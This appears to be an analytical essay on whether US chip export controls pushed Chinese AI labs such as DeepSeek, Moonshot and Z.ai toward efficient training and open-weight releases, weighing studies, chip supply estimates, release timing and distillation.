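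Holidays are another problem. The baseline for the October 2022 controls is the week that ended on 6 October, and China's National Day holiday ran from 1 to 7 October. Chinese programmers would have made more forks in the following weeks whatever Washington did. Subtracting the change in other repositories removes this effect only if both groups of repositories rebound by the same number of forks, and busy repositories probably rebound by more. (The December 2024 event has the opposite problem, because Thanksgiving fell in its baseline week and would have lowered the American starting point.)

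The four events also differ in relevance. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidises chip factories in the United States and took no chips away from Chinese labs. Few programmers outside research had any use for a large language model at the time of the two 2022 events, which came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year. Other AI releases also came close to the events. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion two weeks after the CHIPS Act, which matters because Jin and colleagues took their language-model repositories from a list of generative-AI projects. DeepSeek published V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 revision of the Export Administration Regulations, and a strong new Chinese model is a more obvious reason than the revision for Chinese programmers to start copying AI code.

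Even a perfect version of this test would not address the openness claim, because forking a repository is different from releasing a model. If a student in Shanghai copies the code for Meta's Llama, the Chinese series goes up even though no Chinese lab has published anything. A lab also needs months to train a model and decide what to do with it, so its response to a new rule would rarely appear within a few weeks.

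The forks could instead be evidence about demand. Jin and colleagues argue that models people can run and modify themselves become more valuable when access to foreign technology is uncertain. They compare this with Huawei, which developed the open operating system OpenHarmony after American restrictions cut it off from parts of Android. The argument is reasonable, but it fits restrictions on software better than restrictions on chips. OpenHarmony replaced software Huawei had lost. An open-weight model can replace a closed American model that Chinese users cannot get, but it does not replace an H100, and it needs chips to run.

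### Counting papers and patents

Jin and colleagues also looked for a shift in research. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers posted on the preprint site arXiv from 2022 to 2025 for terms related to saving compute, such as "quantization", "low-rank adaptation" and "efficient training". They sorted the papers into six categories, including memory, inference and models for phones and other small devices. For each category and quarter, they subtracted the American count from the Chinese count, then calculated how much this gap had changed since the third quarter of 2022. (A caption gives the baseline as 2020, apparently by mistake, since the data start in 2022.) The gap grew after the 2022 controls, and they describe this growth as a rise in China's "relative research emphasis" on efficiency.

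The difference between two countries' counts of efficiency research doesn't measure their relative emphasis on efficiency. For example, China and the United States might each start with 2,000 contributions to AI research, 200 of them on efficiency. If Chinese research triples, American research doubles, and efficiency stays at a tenth of both, China will have 600 contributions on efficiency and the United States will have 400. The difference rises from zero to 200, although neither country's priorities have changed. This is a real concern because Jin and colleagues report that Chinese AI research has grown sharply relative to American research. They also count each author of a paper separately, so a trend toward larger Chinese research teams would have the same effect. Dividing each country's efficiency count by its total AI output would fix most of this.

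The categories are also broad. A paper on fitting an image classifier onto a doorbell camera counts as efficiency research, even though American export rules never limited the chips in doorbell cameras. Training efficiency, the category closest to the efficiency claim, is one of six.

The last part of the study finds that Chinese and American researchers mention Qwen and DeepSeek in their papers at broadly similar rates. Among 46 companies that publish AI research, 35 of them American, firms from each country mention models from both and only modestly prefer their own country's. American patents often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever name Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use the Chinese models but leave them out of legal documents because of political and regulatory risk.

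That may be true, but another possible explanation is the delay in publishing patent applications. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the company files it, so one that mentioned DeepSeek's R1 in the month of its release would have become public in July 2026. Llama and ChatGPT came out about two years before R1, so one would expect them to dominate the patent records so far.

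Jin and colleagues also examined 1,981 American and Chinese open-weight models from a public leaderboard, of which 189 were official releases and 1,792 were versions adapted by outsiders. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, especially among small models. This is a real advantage of openness, because others can keep improving a model after its maker has finished with it. But with so many more adapted versions than official ones, the best adapted version will look good partly through luck or because somebody trained it to do well on the leaderboard's tests.

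### What sanctions did to other Chinese firms

Economists have studied earlier American restrictions with better data. Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, used patents from both countries to measure how closely their technologies are connected. The two systems count as fully integrated if patents from each country cite the other's patents as readily as their own, and as completely decoupled if neither country cites the other. Integration increased over the period studied, 2000 to 2021.

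Chinese firms in more decoupled industries filed more patents, but their profits, productivity and market values fell. In a summary of the work, Han and colleagues call this costly "reinventing the wheel". DeepSeek's workarounds for the H800's limits are a similar case.

They also studied firms on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist. The sanctioned firms became less profitable and innovated less, and so did their downstream partners, which build on their technology. Upstream firms, whose technology the sanctioned industries build on, became more productive and did more original research. For the efficiency claim, the sanctioned firms are a better comparison than the upstream firms because AI labs have also lost access to an American input. Chinese chip makers have the most to gain from chip controls because they can sell to customers who used to buy from Nvidia.

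Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) also found in *Technological Decoupling?* that sanctions reduced the number and quality of targeted Chinese firms' patents. The declines were smaller, but still present, at firms that already had many patents or worked close to the American technological frontier. This could help explain why strong labs such as DeepSeek did well under the controls.

Neither study deserves too much weight here, because both measure innovation by patents, and a lab that learns to train a good model on fewer chips may never patent anything. Cao and colleagues also attribute the decline mainly to lost collaboration with American inventors, whereas the chip rules still let Chinese AI researchers read American papers and publish their own. Still, these results don't support the idea that cutting a firm off from foreign technology generally makes it more inventive.

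### Was DeepSeek ahead of the normal trend?

If export controls pushed Chinese labs to be more efficient, those labs should stand out from labs that could buy any chip. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that they did not. He started from a guess that better methods cut the cost of training a given model about fourfold a year. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older but was about a factor of two behind the leading American models on the cost curve. By his estimate, a year of progress should make a model of the same quality four times cheaper and a model a factor of two worse eight times cheaper, so he concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best".

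If Sonnet cost between $20 million and $40 million to train, V3, at a reported $5.6 million, was 3.6 to 7.2 times cheaper. On Amodei's assumptions, seven to ten months of progress and the difference in quality should together have made it 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper. V3 could therefore have been well behind the cost trend or somewhat ahead of it.

The conclusion depends heavily on the factor of two. *Anthropic CEO*, a reply on the AI platform Hugging Face, objects that the Sonnet that beat V3 at coding was a later version, not the one Anthropic had released months earlier. If V3 was as good as the earlier version, the expected saving falls to between 2.2 and 3.2 times, and V3 was ahead of the trend by a factor of about three at most. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, as the head of a competitor and a supporter of stricter controls. But even by the more generous calculation, V3 was a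 good result in a field where costs were already falling quickly, and its saving was far smaller than the hundredfold one that some headlines suggested.

A better point in the reply is that Chinese open models were on their own curve and catching up. In July 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones. If he was right, and V3 was roughly on the American trend five months later, DeepSeek had improved much faster than the trend. A chip shortage could have contributed, but so could copying, since a lab that is behind can adopt methods that others have already tested.

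DeepSeek's background is another possible explanation. Gregory Allen, a technology policy researcher, told a congressional committee that some of DeepSeek's methods show the influence of High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, which already had experience with intensive computing optimisation. Amodei likewise thought that the controls were "not the main factor" and that DeepSeek had very talented engineers. High-Flyer's experience would also explain why DeepSeek did more low-level engineering of this kind than other Chinese start-ups under the same rules.

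### American labs economise too

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared developers more systematically. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to separate the effects of training compute, release period, developer and all other factors on a model's score. They converted each developer's effect into a compute factor. A developer with a factor of 5 gets the results that a typical small developer would need five times as much compute to match.

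The middle column of the table gives these factors. The last column gives the results of a regression on the 61 larger models from major developers, converted in the same way, with DeepSeek set at 1.

| Developer | Country | All models, compared with small developers | Larger models, compared with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | United States | 60.5 | 1.3 |
| 01.AI | China | 23 | 0.6 |
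| xAI | United States | 13 | 7.0 |
| OpenAI | United States | 10 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic | United States | 9 | 2.4 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 7 | 0.2 |
| Google | United States | 6 | 1.1 |
| Meta | United States | 5 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3 | 1 |

Efficiency varies widely among the Chinese labs. Among all models, 01.AI is about ten times as efficient as DeepSeek, with Alibaba between them. Among larger models, DeepSeek is about seven times as efficient as Meta, which fits the earlier comparison between V3 and Llama, but only about as efficient as Google. If export controls had been the main influence on efficiency, one would expect the labs subject to them to be more alike.

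These estimates are rough. DeepSeek's factor of 2.3 is not statistically distinguishable from 1, and neither are those of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft's very large figure comes largely from small models that it trained on text generated by larger ones, and the calculation does not include the compute used to produce that text. The study also excludes reasoning models such as R1. Efficiency varies widely even within a single company. After allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

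Mertens and colleagues also checked whether developers that train smaller models are more efficient, which is close to a direct test of the effect of scarcity. They estimated that these developers are more efficient, but the estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant. They suggest that such a pattern could also arise because it is easier to experiment and optimise at a small scale.

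They attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to the amount of training compute. For closed models, however, they had to use outside estimates of that compute, including about 4 × 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Such estimates may be badly wrong, and if they are too high, they make a lab look less efficient than it is. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took considerably fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models.

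The disclosure is some evidence against the idea that abundant chips make labs wasteful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25 operations for its main training run, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most about ten times as much, and many used much less than that. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's figure also includes the later stages of training, which the V4-Pro figure leaves out. A commenter there points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models. But Kaplan's statement also covers models that advanced the frontier, so it is not limited to cheap versions for everyday use.

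Export controls didn't restrict Anthropic's supply of chips, but it still had good reasons to economise. Chips used in a training run can't be used for experiments or paying customers, and a smaller model is cheaper to serve for as long as people use it. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) had made the same point about American labs, which also have to get the best model they can from a fixed compute budget. Liang told investors that American labs don't learn to cut costs because they don't have to, but Kaplan's figures suggest that they did learn and published less about it.

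Labs with and without chip limits both became much more efficient, which removes the main reason for thinking that the controls must have been responsible for DeepSeek's efficiency. DeepSeek might still have been less efficient without the limits, even if Anthropic was efficient for other reasons. The direct evidence for an effect of the controls is still the handful of H800 workarounds.

### When each lab started to publish

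The claim that export controls pushed Chinese labs toward open weights is easier to check against release dates, because all the labs faced the same American rules. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) gives release dates for several of the labs. The table adds earlier models and other companies, and divides the releases at 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1.

| Lab | Notable open-weight models before R1 | Notable open-weight models from R1 onward |
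|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-130B (August 2022), ChatGLM-6B (March 2023), GLM-4-9B (June 2024) | GLM-4.5 (July 2025) |
| Alibaba | Qwen-7B (August 2023), Qwen2 (June 2024), Qwen2.5 (September 2024) | Qwen3 (April 2025) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Coder (November 2023), V2 (May 2024), V3 (December 2024) | R1 (January 2025) |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-01 (January 2025) | MiniMax-M1 (June 2025) |
| Moonshot | None of its main models | Moonlight (February 2025), Kimi K2 (July 2025) |
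| Baidu | None of its main models | Ernie 4.5 (June 2025) |
| ByteDance | None of its main models | Seed-OSS-36B (August 2025) |

Z.ai was already in the habit of publishing before the first American chip controls. Two months before they began, it offered researchers the weights of GLM-130B, which it had developed with Tsinghua University. The licence did not allow commercial use, so the model was less open than today's releases.

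After October 2022 the labs made different choices about publishing their models. Alibaba and DeepSeek published most of their important models, Z.ai published smaller ones, and Moonshot, Baidu and ByteDance kept theirs closed for more than two years. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, was one of China's best-known defenders of closed models. Export controls affected all of these labs, so they can't by themselves explain why some published their models and others didn't. Differences between the companies must also be part of the explanation.

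The number of chips each lab had for serving customers may help explain which labs released open weights. A lab that can't meet demand loses little by letting others host its model. The labs' choices partly fit this explanation. ByteDance had one of China's largest computing fleets and kept its main Doubao models closed through 2025, while DeepSeek and Z.ai, which released open weights, had no cloud of their own. Alibaba is a partial exception because it has a large cloud but published many models, though it kept its largest, Qwen3-Max, closed.

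Moonshot and Baidu fit this pattern less well. Moonshot had no cloud either, and its Kimi chatbot broke down under heavy traffic in March 2024, but the company waited another sixteen months to release K2. Baidu had a cloud and still released the weights of its flagship model. ByteDance also differs from DeepSeek in more than its chips, because it already had a hugely popular chatbot and did not need free weights to get noticed. With seven companies and so many differences between them, nobody can isolate the effect of serving capacity.

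### Following DeepSeek

The timing of the later releases suggests that labs copied DeepSeek. R1 made DeepSeek, then a little-known company, world-famous within a week. In February 2025 Moonshot published Moonlight, a small model, and Baidu announced that it would open Ernie 4.5 at the end of June. The same month, Baidu's Robin Li told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much open release helps a model win users. Meinhardt and colleagues call Baidu's decision a U-turn and attribute it to competitive pressure from successful open models.

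Competition from free models can push labs to release their weights even without a chip shortage. Once customers can download a very good model for free, a closed model that is only slightly better is hard to sell, so its owner gives up less by publishing it. This competition also affects licences. Alibaba had restricted the use of some Qwen2.5 models, and DeepSeek's licence for V3 limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. DeepSeek released R1 a month after V3 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and Alibaba released Qwen3 in April under a similarly permissive licence.

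The main rival explanation is the American decision of April 2025 to require licences for the H20, the best chip Chinese labs could still buy for inference. Ernie 4.5, K2 and GLM-4.5 all came out in the four months after it, so the decision may have strengthened the case for openness at some labs. But it can't have started the change, because Moonlight, Baidu's announcement and R1's permissive licence all came before it.

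MiniMax is an exception to the imitation explanation because it published MiniMax-01 a few days before DeepSeek released R1. It can't have been reacting to R1's fame, although DeepSeek's V2 and V3 were already well known in the industry. Tencent had also published a large model, Hunyuan-Large, by November 2024, when *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) discussed it. Chinese companies were therefore already moving toward openness before R1, which accelerated the trend.

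Imitation explains why other labs followed DeepSeek, but not why DeepSeek published its models. The chip controls could have contributed indirectly to the imitation if they made DeepSeek more efficient and R1's low cost made the model famous. Each step is plausible, but R1 also attracted attention because it showed users its reasoning, came with a free app and came from China. The controls are a poor explanation for DeepSeek's own openness, which it had settled on by May 2023, when it could still buy the H800.

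OpenAI also changed course after R1. Within two weeks, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, though it kept its best models closed. Export controls did not restrict OpenAI's chip purchases. If DeepSeek's success still led OpenAI to release an open-weight model, it could have led Baidu to do so too.

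### Open weights without an export ban

Several Western companies had published their models long before R1. Meta made Llama 2 available for commercial use in July 2023, and the French start-up Mistral released its first model that September. Many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, so they learned the practice of publishing models partly from an American company that had no trouble getting chips.

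These companies had ordinary commercial reasons to release open weights. Meta earns its money from advertising rather than from selling access to models, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that he did not want Meta to rely on a competitor's closed technology. Mistral was a small newcomer that needed attention, and some of its customers wanted to run models on their own machines. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models, as The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon also sells cloud computing, so like Alibaba it can earn money when customers run a free model on its servers. Nvidia has joined other companies in arguing for American open models, which could increase demand for its chips.

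Companies that release the weights of their best models, in any country, tend to be behind the leaders or to make their money from something other than selling models. That pattern accounts for Meta, Mistral and Amazon as well as Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, so export controls aren't needed to explain why the Chinese labs release their weights.

The controls may still encourage openness in one way, by holding back the whole Chinese industry, as Yang Zhilin's remark about labs that are behind suggested. This is the most defensible version of the openness claim, but a lab can fall behind without chip limits. Meta had hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's best chips, yet it fell behind OpenAI and Google and still published Llama.

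## The chips the labs had, and what happened when access tightened

The efficiency claim and the openness claim both depend on Chinese labs having been short of chips. The shortage was much worse at some labs than at others, and companies rarely publish what chips they own. Governments have changed the supply several times since 2025, which allows a rough test of the efficiency claim. If a lab loses chips and its next model comes late, better methods have not replaced the missing compute. If the lab keeps its schedule and trains an equally good model with less compute, the efficiency claim looks stronger.

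### What DeepSeek owned

High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the first controls. RAND calls the resulting cluster Asia's first of that size. Analysts usually compare such holdings in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. An A100 is a little under a third as fast as an H100 by this measure, so the cluster was equivalent to about 3,150 H100s.

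In theory, High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s could have completed V3's main training run, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, in 37 days at a third of their top speed. In practice it would have taken longer, because High-Flyer had bought a version with slow links between chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s instead. Nvidia introduced that chip in March 2023, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), and could sell it in China until that autumn. So by DeepSeek's account, training V3 did not require any chip that American rules had kept out of China.

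Estimates of DeepSeek's later holdings conflict. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, made up of about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. Some commentators misread this as 50,000 H100s. An H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing speed, so the whole mix had the computing power of about 24,500 H100s.

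SemiAnalysis's figure is close to the 20,000 chips that Liang Wenfeng apparently reported to investors in May 2026. But he also said most of those had arrived in the previous month or two, which would mean DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before then. He may have left out chips used for inference, and outsiders can't check SemiAnalysis's figure. If that figure was right, V3's cluster used only about a tenth of DeepSeek's stronger chips, and the shortage that supposedly forced the company to economise was fairly mild.

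The H20 remained legal to sell to Chinese companies until April 2025, and Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended that month. At roughly $12,000 each, that is about 380,000 chips, equivalent to about 57,000 H100s in calculating speed and considerably more for inference. In that period Chinese companies were shorter of training chips than of inference chips, which counts against the theory that labs published weights because they could not serve their customers.

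### Rented and smuggled chips

A lab can train models on chips it neither owns nor imports. Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to reporting by The Information cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia, according to coverage linked in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

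If The Information is right, Moonshot built Kimi K3 largely with American chips that the export controls did not yet cover. Yet the model is one of the main examples used to argue that Chinese labs have learned to do without American chips.

Smuggling added to the supply, but nobody knows by how much. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The low figure would hardly matter for the country as a whole, while the high one would be enough to supply several labs the size of DeepSeek.

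### What Huawei can supply

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia in 2026, because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them. In the longer version of this analysis, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

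Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950 of 2026, is in one respect a step back from its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C. The 950 delivers about half an H100's performance on 8-bit numbers, whereas the 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. The 910C contained processors made by the Taiwanese company TSMC and memory from South Korea. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with less advanced equipment. Larger processors are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei made the 950's processors smaller.

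Memory limits production even more. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory because China makes so little of the high-bandwidth kind. Another 430,000 or so use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The December 2024 American restriction on memory therefore seems to matter a great deal, although it attracted less attention than the rules on finished chips.

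Huawei compares better on price. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the fast-memory version of Huawei's 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar, but the two chips are equal in memory speed per dollar, which often matters more when a model is generating answers. Software is a bigger problem for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

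The best evidence of what this means in practice is Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), a study of one of the largest AI data centres in China, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out which Huawei chips would have been available to fill them. They estimate that about 113,000 chips are running there, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. The 90% interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because satellite images don't show what is in the racks. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

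| Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3 | 2,048 |
| High-Flyer's A100s | 3,150 |
| DeepSeek in May 2026, according to Liang | 20,000 |
| DeepSeek in January 2025, according to SemiAnalysis | 24,500 |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 |
| H200s in storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 |
| Huawei's whole output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
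| Nvidia's whole output in 2026 | 23 million |

These figures measure theoretical speed, and the real performance of Huawei's chips is probably lower. But the table also shows that China has enough chips for a single training run at the scale its labs have used. If every chip at Horinger worked as productively as DeepSeek's H800s did, the site could complete the main run for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about four days. Nobody could do this in practice, because Huawei owns the chips, many customers presumably share them, and keeping 100,000 of them busy on one job is very hard. The labs lack enough compute of their own to run experiments, train much larger models and serve customers all at once.

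### RAND's argument that the controls had gaps

In February 2025, RAND argued that DeepSeek did well because the controls had gaps, an alternative to the view that they had backfired. The first rules let Nvidia sell the H800, and the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but didn't fix it until October 2023. TSMC had made at least hundreds of thousands of processors for Huawei in violation of the rules. The plan to restrict memory became public in July 2024 and the rule followed in December, so Chinese companies had five months to stockpile. RAND added that controls take time to work because labs keep using the chips they already have.

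RAND's details are sound, but it probably exaggerates how much a faster rule would have hampered V3. It points out that without the H800, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which compute 6.7 times more slowly. A cluster of the same size would have needed about a year instead of 54 days, or DeepSeek could have bought about 13,700 H20s for about $165 million and still finished in 54 days. That expense would have been painful but not impossible for a company backed by a hedge fund, and DeepSeek also had the A100s.

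RAND's reply to the efficiency claim is weaker. RAND argues that if less compute led to better innovation, small start-ups would lead the field instead of the companies with the most chips. But a start-up could be twice as efficient as OpenAI and still fall far behind it.

If gaps in the controls left DeepSeek with plenty of legal chips, the shortage had barely begun, and V3 is poor evidence either that controls fail or that they make labs efficient. RAND's reasoning can also be misused, because anyone can explain every Chinese success by a gap and every Chinese delay by the controls. To avoid this, it is necessary to look at what happened when the gaps closed.

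### The H20 ban and DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei chips

The US government blocked H20 sales to China from April to July 2025. Chinese labs did not slow down noticeably, and Moonshot's K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 both came out in July. But this is weak evidence about the ban's effect on training. Companies had just bought hundreds of thousands of H20s, the chip was mainly useful for inference, and both labs must have settled their model designs well before they could react to the ban. The episode doesn't show that the labs could manage without the chips, let alone that losing them made the models better.

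In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next reasoning model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. According to the newspaper, the training problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned launch in May, though slow data labelling also contributed. DeepSeek's next major model, V4, did not appear until 2026, more than a year after V3.

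DeepSeek had some of the best low-level engineers in the industry, and they had already written custom code to get around the H800's defects. They were the team in China most likely to make up for bad hardware with software, so their failure with the Huawei chips suggests that such skill has limits, at least within a few months. American rules were only part of the cause, since DeepSeek apparently tried the Huawei chips under pressure from Beijing and still had Nvidia chips to fall back on.

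The shortage influenced DeepSeek's later designs. Hugging Face notes that the documentation for V3.1, released in August 2025, described a new number format as meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. A month later, V3.2-Exp ran on Huawei and Cambricon chips from the day it was released. Hugging Face sees these as innovations driven by scarcity, which seems fair. But making a model run on a different chip does not by itself reduce the compute it needs, and it took engineering time that could have gone to other work.

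Some Chinese companies have trained models on domestic hardware. Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips to continue training an existing model, and Ant Group used a mixture of Nvidia, Huawei and Cambricon chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can be used to train a model of that size. The number of chips does not suggest much efficiency, since DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for V3, although Meituan's chips are weaker and its run may have been larger.

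### The H200s that mostly did not arrive

A looser chip supply could test whether export controls pushed labs toward efficient open-weight models. If they did, labs with many new chips should put less effort into saving compute and publish fewer of their models.

The policy reversals have not provided this test. In August 2025 the Commerce Department began licensing H20 sales again in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese regulators then reportedly told companies to cancel their Nvidia orders. In 2026 Washington allowed H200 sales, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The H200s stored in Hong Kong in November were worth about two-thirds of everything Huawei will produce this year.

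### Distillation as a rival explanation

Chinese models may be cheap partly because their makers learn from American ones. In distillation, a lab sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the trial and error that made those answers good. The stronger model's reasoning is especially useful because the lab's model can learn the steps as well as the result, so American labs tend to hide it.

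Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had tied more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI said users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. If each exchange with Claude produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 46 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of what Moonshot used to train K2. At $25 per million tokens, that would cost a little over $1 million. So distillation cannot replace the bulk of a model's training, but it could be a very cheap substitute for part of the later stages, in which a lab teaches the model to reason, write code and use tools.

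On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They are right that it is standard, but it could still account for much of a lab's progress.

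An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the technical evidence better. V3 needed about a tenth of Llama's operations per token because of its design, which doesn't depend on distillation. Distillation might explain why V3 scored so well for a model that took so little computation. DeepSeek said in its *Nature* paper on R1 that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on other models' output, but that web pages in the data contained answers from OpenAI's models.

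American labs have since made their models harder to distil. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed the company's work, and that it had started to distil models from Google and Meta instead. The slowdown after Moonshot lost access to Claude's answers suggests that its own methods did not account for all of its progress. But because it could switch to other models, safeguards at two labs may cause only a temporary delay.

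Distillation is plausibly itself a response to scarcity, since a lab with few chips has more reason to rely on experiments that others have run. But this changes what the efficiency claim means, because a lab that saves compute by distilling depends on American labs to train the stronger model first, and those labs can make distillation harder.

### The delays of November 2026

The American rule of 19 November 2026 closed the largest remaining gap in the export controls by restricting rented chips. A data centre just below the licensing threshold would have about 750 H100s. At the rate DeepSeek got from its H800s, K2's training run would take about four and a half months there, and V4-Pro's would take more than 14 months. K3's would take about two and a half years if Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as V4-Pro. A lab could rent small numbers of chips in several places, but splitting one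 run between distant data centres is difficult.

A week later, Reuters reported that Z.ai had fallen behind with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. One person said the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

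When the rule took effect, Z.ai was already going to miss November or come very close, so the rule is unlikely to have caused the original delay. It is only a reason to expect a longer one. That prediction also implies that Z.ai still uses American chips abroad, even though it has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips.

Moonshot's forecast is more dramatic. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would put Kimi K4 in about the middle of 2027. The six months must include intermediate models, because K3 came out a year after K2. The gap between K3 and K4 would therefore be about the same as the gap between K2 and K3, but Moonshot's own people still expect to progress more slowly. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, where progress depends on research compute to the power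 0.45, a lab with the same staff would have to lose nearly four-fifths of its research compute to progress half as fast. By that estimate, if the forecast is honest, Moonshot gets most of its compute from abroad.

All of this comes from unnamed people, and only one of them gave the cause of Z.ai's delay. Employees of a late project also have an obvious reason to blame Washington. But Tencent, which makes the Hunyuan models, has said something similar publicly. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that limits on rented and owned computing power would inevitably affect training, and that the next Hunyuan model might take longer. 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, adds that Tencent was leaving some prepaid contracts for computing power, but that its inference and cloud revenue were unaffected for now.

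According to TMTPost, a Chinese business news site, Lau also said that Tencent's compute efficiency was rising quickly every year and that it had already trained its latest model, Hy4, very efficiently. He still expected a delay. In Caixin's summary, he thinks the American embargo will slow AI down but Chinese suppliers will catch up. Tencent was also renting out chips to other companies at the time, so it can't have been desperately short of them for every purpose.

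Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Rental prices may also reflect the shortage. The Business Times reports that an index price for renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, while Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The drop could have other causes.

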